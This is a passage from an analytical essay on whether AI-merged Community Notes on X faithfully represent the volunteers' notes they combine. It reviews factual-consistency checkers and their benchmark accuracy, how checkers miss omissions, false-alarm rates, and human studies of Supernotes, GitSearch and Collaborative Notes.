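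Checkers also differ in how they score. *SummaC* (2021) found that entailment models work best on single sentences, so it compares texts sentence by sentence. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024) describes AlignScore, which splits the source into chunks of about 350 tokens (word fragments), scores each summary sentence against its best-matching chunk and averages the results. A summary with nine perfect sentences and one invented one could still score 0.9. The small model in *MiniCheck* was trained on synthetic documents, many of which support a claim only if the reader combines two sentences. It performed nearly as well as GPT-4 at about 1/400 of the cost.

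### Accuracy on current benchmarks

Researchers compare checkers on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 datasets in which experts have marked whether documents support a claim, according to LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*. The ranking uses balanced accuracy, which averages how often a checker accepts supported claims and how often it rejects unsupported ones, so guessing scores 50%. The 2026 figures below come from *ThinknCheck* (2026), which describes a very small checker, and from Hobbs and Hinson's *GauntletScore* (2026), which describes a product their company sells.

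| Checker | Reported | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SummaC, better version | 2024 | 67.9% |
| AlignScore | 2024 | 70.4% |
| MiniCheck, best version in the original study | 2024 | 74.7% |
| GPT-4 | 2024 | 75.3% |
| ThinknCheck | April 2026 | 78.1% |
| nimble-v4-max, by Bespoke Labs | November 2026 | 79.5% |
| GauntletScore | November 2026 | 79.5% |

The 2024 figures cover only the ten datasets then in the collection, so the comparison across years is rough. Still, a gain of four or five points in two and a half years is small, given how much models improved at most other tasks.

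Checkers with similar scores can behave very differently. GauntletScore, which combines three models from different companies, kept 82% of supported claims and caught 77% of unsupported ones. One of its component models alone kept 89% and caught 67%. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) compared two checkers whose scores differed by about a point. On 5 of 14 datasets, both checkers flagged fewer than half of the claims that at least one of them flagged.

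Godbole and Jia also found that when an unsupported claim in a summary or long answer reused much of the source's wording, checkers caught it only about half the time. A merged note typically reuses the volunteers' words and adds a few new ones, so many of its errors would be of this kind.

The part of LLM-AggreFact most like a merged note consists of news summaries about three sentences long, which each checker has to accept or reject whole. GauntletScore caught 33 of the 57 unsupported summaries there, and its component model caught 21. Hobbs and Hinson examined the 15 summaries that GauntletScore judged correctly and the component model did not, and found that eight of them differed because GauntletScore read one sentence at a time. Splitting therefore seems to help with whole summaries, though it made little difference in *MiniCheck*, where most claims were single sentences.

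Accuracy also depends on the subject. A larger version of MiniCheck scored 77.4% on LLM-AggreFact but 50.0%, no better than guessing, on a set of scientific claims. ThinknCheck scored 64.7% on the scientific claims. A platform that wants to merge health notes would have to test its checker on them.

All the datasets in LLM-AggreFact date from 2024 or earlier, so they don't measure how well checkers catch errors by current models. Bao and colleagues built the hardest test of that period from articles whose summaries existing detectors had disagreed about, and detectors were right only about half the time. By May 2025, o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, had reached 84% balanced accuracy on the same benchmark, according to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*. But o3-mini also received human-annotated examples, and a platform would have to prepare such examples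 for merged notes.

Some of the checkers' apparent mistakes are errors in the labels. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) found wrong labels in such benchmarks, along with examples so ambiguous that the researchers moved them to a separate dataset. *Averaging Bias* reports that people often approve a summary if most of its sentences are faithful, although the definition requires all of them to be. The researchers reviewed summaries that people had approved but in which five model judges had all flagged a sentence. Depending on the dataset, 50% to 89% of the flagged sentences were unfaithful, so a checker that caught those errors would be marked wrong.

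Bad labels can't explain all of the disagreement between automatic checks and people. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) compared several automatic methods, including seven model judges, with human annotators on question answering. The methods agreed with a human annotator much less than two human annotators agreed with each other, and strict methods tended to reject correct elaborations.

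### When a claim depends on several notes

*MiniCheck* assumes that every supported claim has at least one document that supports it on its own. It scores a claim against each document, keeps the best score and ignores contradictions, which are rare in its benchmark. These choices make sense for that benchmark, which doesn't require a checker to combine evidence from separate documents, but they are a poor fit for volunteers' notes.

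This example uses two of the notes about the poisoned tap water and adds a third. Volunteer A reports the burst pipe and the town's May 3 warning, B reports that the hospital had treated 12 people by May 6, and D, the added volunteer, writes that no pipe had burst. The table gives invented entailment scores for three claims from a merged note, first against each volunteer's note and then against all three notes pooled into one text. A claim passes if it scores at least 0.5.

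| Claim in the merged note | A | B | D | Best single score | Pooled score | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pipe had burst. | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.97, passes | 0.60, passes | Disputed |
| By three days after the town's warning, the hospital had treated 12 people. | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.30, fails | 0.93, passes | Supported |
| The burst pipe made 12 people ill. | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.20, fails | 0.75, passes | Unsupported |

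Scoring a claim against each note and keeping the highest score passes the claim about the burst pipe because A supports it. D's denial has no effect because it produces a low score, as an unrelated note would. The same method rejects the correct statement about the hospital because the date of the warning appears only in A and the number of patients only in B. Pooling the notes fixes that, but a checker can then easily take the burst pipe and the 12 patients to be cause and effect because they appear in the same text. Each method gets only one of the three claims right.

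Checking a document in pieces can lead a checker to reject claims it would otherwise accept. Godbole and Jia made a checker read long documents in chunks. When no single chunk contained all the wording that a claim shared with the document, the checker changed its verdict from supported to unsupported more than 10% of the time on 8 of 11 datasets. *LongSearchEval* (2026), a test of web search agents, instead pools the sources. Its judge considers all the cited pages together and must choose one of three verdicts, none of which means that the sources disagree.

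Conflicts like the one over the pipe are the easiest of these problems to fix. In *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026) subtract the strongest contradiction score from the strongest support score. If the burst pipe has a support score of 0.97 and D's note contradicts it with a score of 0.98, the result is −0.01. Any result at or below zero flags the whole text, even if the average is good. They designed this for chunks of one document, but it would work with separate notes too. *ConflictScore*, by Liu and colleagues, checks the sources one by one. Using Gemini 3.5 Flash, this check correctly identified whether sources conflicted in 93% of 2,293 examples. The researchers examined 50 of the errors and found that 28 were faults in the benchmark's labels.

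Checking against each note separately rejects both the correct statement about the hospital and the invented link between the pipe and the illness, and checking against the pooled text accepts both. A program can use that pattern to find claims that depend on combining notes, but a person would probably have to decide which combinations are sound.

Checkers have done badly when they had to judge such links themselves. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) had a model retell summaries of books and television episodes with the events in a different order, so that the story implied false causes. They measured how well checkers' scores separated the true versions from the false ones, on a scale where 50 is guessing. FActScore got 50, two versions of SummaC got 52 and 56, and AlignScore got 57. The best model judge, GPT-4o mini, got 64.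 Larger and newer models may well do better. Zheng and colleagues improved on the claim-by-claim checkers by also checking the order of events. That would help with dates but not with a misplaced "However".

Automatic checks can also miss mixed identities. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes paragraphs that blend two people with the same name. Each fact is true of one of them, so a checker that takes facts one by one can accept the whole paragraph. A checker can catch this error by requiring a single person's page to support all the facts presented as being about one person. Summaries that merge notes about two hospitals in one town would need a similar rule.

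*CoVer* (2026) distinguishes disagreement between sources about one fact from a claim whose parts deserve different verdicts, such as a correct attribution with a false cause. This distinction would help a reviewer, who needs to attribute each version of a disputed fact to its source but can fix a false cause by deleting a few words.

### Looking for what is missing

Support checks miss lost caveats, as they miss other omissions, because they only test whether the sources support what the summary says. "Studies of the spray have had mixed results" passes, and its failure to mention adults and children doesn't lower any score.

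Dropped hedges are hard to catch even though the claim is still there. Programs often search for matching passages by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) measured how close different wordings were to a confident statement that Alice is an administrator. Versions with "probably", "might" or "reportedly" scored 0.91 or 0.92 out of 1, about the same as a confident paraphrase at 0.90. The search can therefore return "The spray may help" as a close match for "The spray helps", and the scoring step then has to detect the difference.

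A separate check for hedges can help. In *FACTWASH* (2026), a model labels sentences one at a time by whether they express doubt and whether they credit a source, and a program compares the labels before and after a rewrite. On real-world text, the full system caught 95% of the problems, and 73% of its flags were right. But on a set of summaries from earlier research, it also flagged 37.5% of the sentences that had no problems.

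The more general remedy is to reverse the test by having a model list the important claims in the sources, with their conditions, and then look for each one in the summary. A support check would probably accept the summary "The spray shortened colds in adults but not in children." The reverse test would find both trial results but report that the size of the benefit and the inconclusive study were missing.

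Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested how well models detect added or altered material compared with missing facts. They built 500 pairs of medical notes, each an accurate note and a copy with one error, and had models score the notes against transcripts of the consultations. Eight judge designs gave the flawed copy the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs when it contained added or altered material, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing. Guessing would give 50%. Prompts that also asked about completeness mostly made the judges flag more notes overall. Two designs with such prompts flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with omissions, but also 32% of the complete ones.

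Listing the facts first worked better. A system that extracted facts from the transcript and looked for each one in the note flagged 25% of the notes with omissions and 3% of the complete notes. A single prompt that did both steps in one call flagged 37% and 6%. Even the more sensitive method missed nearly two-thirds of the notes with omissions, and neither method worked when the missing fact also appeared elsewhere in the note. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors caught roughly a quarter to a third of omissions and a similar share of other errors. People may therefore not share the models' particular weakness with omissions, though they also miss many errors.

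The reverse test also needs a definition of "important". When Fox and colleagues had two leading models grade the same medical details by severity, the models agreed barely more than chance (0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect). With a written rubric, another pair of models reached 0.66. *OmitEHR* (2026) instead learns what matters from clinicians' past summaries. It ranks the source sentences by importance and shows a reviewer any of the top K that the AI summary doesn't cover. A larger K finds more omissions but gives the reviewer more to read. The test should be easier for three Community Notes than for a medical record, because the notes contain so few claims that a platform could check them all.

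*COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) describes another method, which doesn't need a judge. It changes a fact in the source and measures how much the probability a language model assigns to the same summary drops. Changing "adults" to "children" in note A should make "The spray shortened colds in adults" much less likely but hardly affect "The spray shortens colds." The signal weakened substantially when the wording changed but the meaning didn't, which is a serious drawback for merged notes because merging usually involves rewording.

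### Reviewing a thousand claims

How often a checker's flags are right depends on how common errors are, as well as on the checker's accuracy. Suppose a platform's merged notes contain 1,000 claims, of which 50 are unsupported. The checker catches 80% of the unsupported claims and wrongly flags 10% of the others. It then flags 40 unsupported claims and 95 supported ones, so about 30% of its flags are right.

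| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Supported claims | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 flags (30%) are correct. The checker is still useful, because a reviewer who reads 135 claims instead of 1,000 will see 80% of the errors. Guan measured a review time of 9 seconds per claim with exact source passages. At that rate, reviewing the flagged claims would take about 20 minutes, and reviewing all 1,000 would take two and a half hours. The 10 missed errors would make up 1.2% of the claims that passed.

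With real checkers, a smaller share of the flags would be correct. At the average rates that Hobbs and Hinson report, GauntletScore would flag about 211 of the 1,000 claims, 39 of them correctly. Its component model would flag about 137, 33 of them correctly. GauntletScore, which has the higher balanced accuracy, would therefore find six more errors but raise 68 more false alarms. On the largest dataset in LLM-AggreFact, where 8% of claims are unsupported, about a third of GauntletScore's flags were correct.

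Better writing models would make this problem worse. If only 10 of the 1,000 claims were unsupported, the hypothetical checker would flag 107 claims, of which only eight would actually be unsupported. Hobbs and Hinson point out that false alarms lead people to ignore a checker, and a reviewer who has dismissed a dozen in a row may well dismiss the real error that follows.

Deleting every flagged claim without review would remove 95 supported claims along with the 40 unsupported ones. If one of the 95 is "A trial in children found no benefit", deleting it misleads parents. A system that revises or deletes text automatically should therefore run the reverse test on the result.

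Small error rates per claim add up because platforms publish whole notes. If each note contains six claims and the errors and flags occur at random, about 26% of notes will contain an unsupported claim, but 58% will receive at least one flag. Of the notes with no flags, about 7% will still contain an unsupported claim. Supernotes has many candidates for each post, so it could reject more than half and still have some to choose from. But it would then choose among the remaining notes by predicted votes. If raters like the neat links that checkers miss, the winning note will be more likely to contain one than the average remaining note.

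### Models that check their own kind of writing

A platform might use the same model to write merged notes and to check them. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* raises the concern, in its entry for FACTS Grounding, that a judge model may give higher scores to models from its own family. FACTS Grounding, which tests answers based on a document, combines scores from several judges.

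Evidence that models favor their own summaries is mixed. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) compared models' scores for their own summaries with other evaluators' scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored its own summaries, while Llama 3.1 70B underrated its own. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120b scored its own summaries within 1.5 points of the consensus among judges. It was the only model in the study that judged itself, and the test could have missed a small bias. Even a large gap would be hard to interpret, since a judge may prefer its own text because that text is better, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out.

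For merged notes, shared mistakes may matter more than favoritism. If a model writes "A pipe burst, and so the hospital treated 12 people" because it assumes the burst pipe was the cause, it will probably accept the link when it checks the sentence. A checker from another company may be less likely to repeat the mistake. But requiring two checkers to agree before rejecting a claim can let more errors through, because an error that one checker finds will remain if the other misses it. GauntletScore counts a contradiction only when two of its models agree. In a sample of 2,992 claims, it kept 2.7 percentage points more of the supported claims than its strictest component did alone, but caught 2.0 points fewer of the unsupported ones.

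Human reviewers also miss errors, since they tend to approve a text that is mostly right. They would probably catch more if the platform showed them one claim at a time beside the original notes and hid the model's verdict until they had given their own.

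## How merged corrections compare with individual ones

People usually prefer a merged note to the best volunteer-written note on the same post, but nobody has asked them whether the merged note accurately represents the notes it was made from. The closest test measured whether the links in a note supported its claims, and merged notes did worse than volunteers' notes.

### The Supernotes experiments

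De and colleagues recruited 42 adults in the United States, half of them left-leaning and half right-leaning. Each participant saw 12 posts from a pool of 100, and each post came with two notes in random order. One was a Supernote, and the other was the existing note that had the highest score an hour after a third volunteer had written a note on the post. Participants didn't know which was which. They rated both notes as they would on X and then chose the more helpful one.

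Participants chose the Supernote over the existing note 75.2% of the time. On a scale from 0 ("not helpful") to 1 ("helpful"), the Supernotes averaged 0.76 and the existing notes 0.58. When participants had rated both notes helpful, they still chose the Supernote 68.9% of the time.

X's formula for scoring notes also requires each rater's viewpoint, so the researchers had participants rate ten notes about American politics that had divided X's raters, and used the answers to place each participant on the Community Notes scale. The Supernotes had an average score of 0.32, compared with 0.24 for the existing notes.

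Both averages are below the 0.40 that X requires for display, although the simulated jury had predicted more than 0.40 for every Supernote in the experiment. The averages may be low partly because each note had about five ratings, and the formula penalizes notes with few ratings. The experiment can't show how many of these Supernotes X would have displayed.

Participants also rated the Supernotes higher for clarity, coverage, neutral tone, context and source quality. The differences were largest for context and sources. A Supernote could only use links from volunteers' notes, but it could combine links from several notes and drop the weak ones.

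In a follow-up experiment, 20 people compared Supernotes with merged notes picked at random from the candidates for the same posts. They preferred the Supernote 61.5% of the time, which suggests that the simulated jury finds notes people like better. When both texts drew on the same volunteers' notes, the figure was 59.1%, with a margin of error that reaches down to 50%. De and colleagues conclude that the jury can find a candidate that conveys the same information in a more helpful way, but they didn't check that the information was the same. Two summaries of the same notes differ in their wording and in which points they include, so participants may have preferred a version because it left out a qualifier such as "may".

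### What participants couldn't see

The experiment included a post only if the simulated jury scored its Supernote above 0.40 and above the best existing note. A platform would presumably apply the same rule before publishing, so 75.2% is a reasonable estimate for the Supernotes it would publish. The figure is too high for merged notes in general, because the experiment left out posts whose Supernotes scored too low.

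The researchers also left out any post where a volunteer's note had already reached helpful status, since a Supernote would add nothing there. They therefore compared Supernotes only with notes that hadn't yet reached that status.

The most important limit is that participants saw one existing note beside each Supernote, not all the notes that went into it. If a participant had compared the medical-debt Supernote with the first volunteer's note, they could have noticed that the Supernote added the word "unilaterally", but not that it changed "plans to ban" to "is working to ban", because the original phrase was in the third volunteer's note. None of the questions were about faithfulness, and participants would have needed all the original notes to judge it.

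The experiment also changed two things at once, because a model writes each Supernote and can combine several people's points in it. Participants might have preferred a version of the best existing note that a model had tidied up just as strongly, but no version of the experiment tested that.

### Checking the links

In *GITSEARCH*, Singh, Jaidka and colleagues (2026) had people grade the sources too. They built their own system for writing notes and compared its notes with those from a simplified version of Supernotes, those from a model that searched the web, and volunteers' notes that had reached helpful status. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, wrote all the AI notes. Two evaluators who knew American politics graded the four notes on each of 100 political posts.

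| | Volunteers' approved notes | Simplified Supernote | Web search | GitSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Sources accessible | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Sources support the claims | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Necessary context included | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| Helpfulness, from 1 to 5 | 3.36 | 3.14 | 3.44 | 3.87 |

The simplified Supernotes were about as accurate as the volunteers' notes, but the sources they cited were much less likely to support them. The model may have copied true but badly sourced claims from the volunteers, or attached good links to the wrong claims. The study doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Dead links probably aren't the main cause, because access problems were slightly more common with the web-search notes, which still scored 0.89 for source support.

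Singh and colleagues found that the model that searched the web was just as accurate as the simplified Supernote, and its sources supported its claims more often. These results don't support De and colleagues' expectation that starting from volunteers' notes would introduce fewer errors than letting a model do its own research.

The comparison favors the volunteers' notes more than it appears to. Every post in the test already had a note with helpful status, but the simplified Supernote drew only on notes still waiting for a verdict. A post needed only one such note to qualify, so some of the "merged" notes may have had a single source. Both studies can be right, because Supernotes beat the best of several notes that hadn't earned helpful status, while a simplified version lost to notes that had.

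The simplified version wrote one summary without choosing among candidates. The full system's link filter would have removed some of the dead links, but its simulated jury probably wouldn't have improved how well the sources supported the summary, because the jury never opens a page.

There were only two evaluators, and each graded a separate set of 50 posts, so how often they would have agreed is unknown. If the scores are shares of 100 notes, the 14-point gap in source support has a margin of error of about 11 points, so the gap is probably real but could be small.

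### How GitSearch uses volunteers' notes

GitSearch first uses a model to list what is missing, vague or disputed in the post and in any notes that lack a verdict, and to write a search query for each gap. It then searches the web and writes a short article with sources. Finally, a model with web search switched off turns the article into a note. Its instructions are to omit any claim the article doesn't support and to cite only links that appear in the article.

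In one case, a post said that Democrats had voted to have the government publish child sexual abuse material. Five volunteers wrote notes that disagreed about whether existing law would prevent this. A merging model would have had to pick a side or report the dispute. GitSearch treated the disagreement as a question to research, identified the bill as the Epstein Files Transparency Act, and found that its text explicitly prohibits releasing such material.

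GitSearch scored 0.91 for source support, while ordinary web search scored 0.89 without the same sequence of steps. Reading the sources therefore seems to matter more than the restrictions on GitSearch's final step, which are only instructions that a model can fail to follow. GitSearch had a larger advantage in context, where it scored 0.87 against 0.65 for ordinary web search.

GitSearch also had the advantage of searching later, when reporters had had more time to establish the facts. Volunteers wrote their notes while the news was still developing.

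Human evaluators preferred GitSearch to the simplified Supernote in 81% of comparisons, but GPT-5.2, used as an automatic judge, gave the two systems almost the same average helpfulness score, 3.11 for GitSearch and 3.13 for the simplified Supernote. GPT-5.2 had no web access, so it couldn't check the sources. It also compared each AI-written note with a volunteer's approved note, which might itself have lacked context.

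By design, GitSearch drops a point that only one volunteer made if its search finds no support for it. That is a sensible way to write an accurate correction, but it isn't faithful to the volunteers, so the result shouldn't be presented as a summary of what they said.

### Model writing without merging

Two other studies help separate the effect of merging from the effect of having a model write the note. In one, Wu and colleagues gave models the pages that volunteers had cited in health notes. Some of those pages were irrelevant to the post, which no writer could fix, so the table includes only notes whose sources were relevant. It uses the study's figures to show the share of these notes that GPT-4.1 judged to represent their sources correctly.

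| Writer | Correct use of the sources behind approved notes | Correct use of the sources behind rejected notes |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 84% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model | 85% | 79% |
| Ministral-8B, a small open model | 64% | 60% |

A strong model that was given the evidence almost never misrepresented it, as rated by another model. A small model did worse than the volunteers. The weak source support of the simplified Supernotes is therefore more likely to have come from giving the model only the volunteers' descriptions of the pages than from an unavoidable problem with model writing.

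Volunteers' links are still useful. When o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, chose its own evidence for these health posts, GPT-4.1 judged the volunteer's evidence more useful in 22% of cases. For one post about vaccines and excess deaths, the volunteer found the original study in the medical journal *BMJ*, while o3 found a press release. A merging system that opened the volunteers' links could use their best sources and check their claims.

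In the second study, a field test by Li and Bakker, an AI writer published 1,614 notes on X. It did not use the existing notes, so merging cannot explain any of its advantage. A total of 42,521 people rated its notes or the 1,332 human notes on the same posts.

Some of those people rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post, and they gave the two the same rating 71% of the time. When the ratings differed, the AI note did better in 54.4% of cases, a real but small advantage. The figure for Supernotes was much higher, at 75.2%. The gap doesn't measure the effect of merging, because the studies used different models, posts and raters, and the Supernotes participants had to pick a winner even when they thought both notes were equally good.

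The AI's advantage also depended on the raters' politics. It was 0.10 points among raters near the political center and about 0.01 among those on the right. A laboratory sample split evenly between left and right could therefore produce a different average than the people who rate on X would.

By a direct count, the AI's notes did worse than the human notes, with 13.1% reaching helpful status compared with 18.0%. But the AI had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, and its notes collected a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the human notes. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18.

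Notes can therefore be somewhat more popular just because a model wrote them, and this probably accounts for part of the preference for Supernotes. How much of that preference comes from combining several people's points is unknown.

### Collaborative Notes

With Collaborative Notes, which X introduced in February 2026, the model writes first and people respond. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) analyzed all 19,146 versions that existed by May 5, covering 10,600 posts. Two of the Supernotes researchers, Soham De and Martin Saveski, also worked on this study.

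The process starts when a contributor with a good record of writing helpful notes flags a post. Grok then writes a draft from the post, its replies, any images or video, and any existing notes. Contributors rate the draft and can suggest changes in their own words. Once a draft has at least five ratings, X's formula can score it.

Before replacing a draft, the system checks whether the story has changed, whether it should use the suggestions, and whether the new text differs enough to be worth publishing. It readily replaces a version that raters have rejected, but a version with helpful status is much harder to change. The system tells contributors whether it accepted their suggestion.

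About 40% of suggestions challenged a claim. Another 21% concerned Community Notes policy, mainly whether the post needed a note, and 16% asked for more context. Nearly half of all suggestions contained nothing independently verifiable.

The system adopted 37.7% of the suggestions that criticized a source and 31.3% of those that proposed an edit. It adopted only 1.2% of value judgments and 4% of objections to the use of AI. This pattern is sensible for a fact-check, but it means the final text doesn't represent everything contributors said. For example, a person who thinks a post is an obvious joke and needs no note gains little from a better-written note.

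These adoption figures don't measure faithfulness. De, Slaughter and colleagues gave a version of Grok the old draft, the new draft and the suggestion, and had it decide whether the changes reflected the suggestion. Suppose a contributor to a note about the poisoned tap water had written, "Mention the burst pipe, but nobody has confirmed that it made people ill." A revision that said "A burst pipe may have made people ill" could count as adopting the suggestion, at least partially, even though it hints at a link that the contributor had warned was unconfirmed.

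On average, both the last and best versions of a note scored higher than the first, and notes that went through seven or more versions improved the most. But many notes got worse before they got better.

Some of this improvement may not be real. The best version is the one with the highest score, so it can't score lower than the first. The last version could score lower, but X is more likely to replace low-scoring drafts, and a low score from a handful of ratings is partly bad luck. The next draft would then tend to score higher even if it were no better. The raters also changed, since only 40.9% of the people who rated a first version came back to rate the second.

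De, Slaughter and colleagues looked more closely at 285 revisions that adopted a suggestion and had scores from before and after. Scores rose about 0.085 more for revisions based on a challenge to a claim than for other revisions. Suggestions from people at the political extremes led to smaller gains. Including a link or other verifiable evidence with a suggestion made no clear difference.

### Why so few Collaborative Notes succeed

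Only 1.8% of Collaborative Notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of other AI-written notes and 9.0% of human-written notes from the same period. If the 1.8% counts each version separately, the share of posts that got a helpful Collaborative Note could be as high as 3.3%, which is still low.

Much of the gap seems to come from a lack of raters. A typical Collaborative Note had five, even after the researchers combined all its versions, while a typical human note had 23 and a typical AI note 12. Since a note effectively needs ten ratings to reach helpful status, at least half of the Collaborative Notes had almost no chance, however good they were. Each new version also starts with no ratings, so De, Slaughter and colleagues suggest carrying some earlier ratings forward.

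The raters were also more politically divided than people who rated other notes, and 83% of them had already earned the right to write notes themselves. Raters who can write their own notes may be harder to please.

The posts were also different. More than three-quarters of those with a Collaborative Note had no other note of any kind. These posts may have been obscure or hard to check, or may not have needed a correction.

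The choice of posts can reverse a comparison like this. Across the whole platform, AI-written notes succeed more often than human ones (14.1% versus 9.0%), but on the posts where Li and Bakker's AI wrote notes, the human notes succeeded more often. AI writers mostly get posts that many users have asked about, which attract more raters, whereas people also write notes on posts that hardly anyone sees. The 1.8% figure is therefore good evidence that the current process rarely gets a note displayed, but poor evidence about whether combining people's suggestions produces good notes.

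### How many notes AI writes now

AI now writes at least half of the notes that X displays, nearly all of them without merging anything. Its share grew quickly. In late 2025, Columbia Journalism Review reported that eight AI accounts wrote 5% to 10% of the notes visible each day. From September 2025 to March 2026, according to the R Street Institute, AI wrote 7.4% of all proposed notes and 13.9% of those that reached helpful status. Miller and colleagues found that in June 2026, X's own AI writer alone wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of the helpful ones, and that its notes received 55% of all views of helpful notes.

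In May 2026 the news site Indicator expressed concern that power over the system was passing to "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers". By October the concern had shifted to X itself, which runs the six AI accounts that dominate the program, according to DiResta's *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026).

Supernotes needs several volunteers to write about the same post. Among posts with a helpful note in June 2026, 42% had no proposed note from a person. Miller and colleagues take this as a sign that contributors were satisfied with the AI's note, but contributors may also have been discouraged or slow. A system that merges only human-written notes would have had none to merge on those posts. If it merged AI-written notes as well, three notes that agreed might all have come from the same model.

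### Whether helpful votes measure faithfulness

Helpful votes can't stand in for a check of faithfulness, because a note that misreports the people it summarizes can still win them.

The best argument for relying on votes is that notes on X seem to be accurate, at least on some subjects. Laprevotte cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate. But accuracy and source support don't always go together, as they didn't in the simplified Supernotes. Raters are even less likely to check whether a note is faithful to other volunteers' notes, since they may never read those notes.

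Raters also reject good notes. After a close count in the Los Angeles mayoral race, influencers shared screenshots of changing vote totals as evidence of fraud. Officials, the Associated Press and fact-checkers disputed the claim, and both people and AI writers proposed notes. DiResta reports that none of the notes passed rating. A note can therefore score low because its subject is divisive or because raters thought the post needed no note, even if nothing in the note was wrong.

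In Singh and colleagues' results, the four kinds of notes rank in the same order by helpfulness and by source support, with GitSearch first and the simplified Supernotes last. This is some evidence that helpfulness ratings reflect source support, though with only four kinds of notes the match could be a coincidence. The evaluators also had to grade the sources as part of the task, and someone who has just found that a link doesn't support a claim will probably call the note less helpful. Ordinary raters can vote without opening the links, so their ratings may reflect source support less closely.

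X could get better information from its raters by asking a more specific question. It already tells contributors to Collaborative Notes when it has accepted their suggestions. The same message could show the new text and ask, "Does this say what you meant?" For a Supernote, X could ask the same question of each volunteer whose note the model had used. The volunteers would care about the answer and could give it in a few seconds. But they might object to a fair summary because it left out their favorite point, so their answers would need checking before anyone treated them as an error rate.

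### The missing experiment

Researchers could find out how votes and faithfulness are related by extending the test for unsupported claims outlined earlier and collecting votes on the same notes. They would need about 300 posts, including some on which the merged note looks weak to the simulated jury. For each post, they would prepare five texts:

| Text | What comparing it with the previous text would show |
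|---|---|
| The best existing note, unchanged | Starting point |
| The same note, rewritten by a model | The effect of model writing |
| A merged note picked at random from the candidates | The effect of merging |
| The merged note that the simulated jury likes best | The effect of selecting for votes |
| A jury-selected merged note by a model that has also read the linked pages | The effect of reading the sources |

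One group of people, with a balance of political views, would rate the texts as they would on X, without seeing the original notes. A second group would check every claim against the original notes and the linked pages, without knowing the first group's ratings. The researchers would also show each merged text to the volunteers whose notes it combined. They would use the same model and length limit throughout so that a newer model or a longer note would not determine the result.

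The most important comparison is between the random merged note and the one the jury likes best. If 20% of the random notes and 30% of the selected ones misreported a volunteer, 300 posts would usually be enough to detect the difference, which would mean that choosing notes for their popularity makes them less faithful. The original Supernotes experiment used 100 posts, enough to reliably detect only a difference of about 17 percentage points or more.

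The researchers should also compare votes for faithful and unfaithful merged notes on the same post, since some subjects attract more approval than others. If the unfaithful notes did just as well, a platform would have to check merged notes against their sources before putting them to a vote. If they did clearly worse, votes could catch some of the errors, and the study would show which kinds.

Checking the claims would be most of the work. There would be five texts for each of 300 posts, with about six claims in each text, or about 9,000 claims in total. At Guan's rate of 9 seconds per claim, one person could compare them all with the volunteers' notes in about 23 hours. Reading the linked pages would take much longer, so the researchers might do that only for a random sample.
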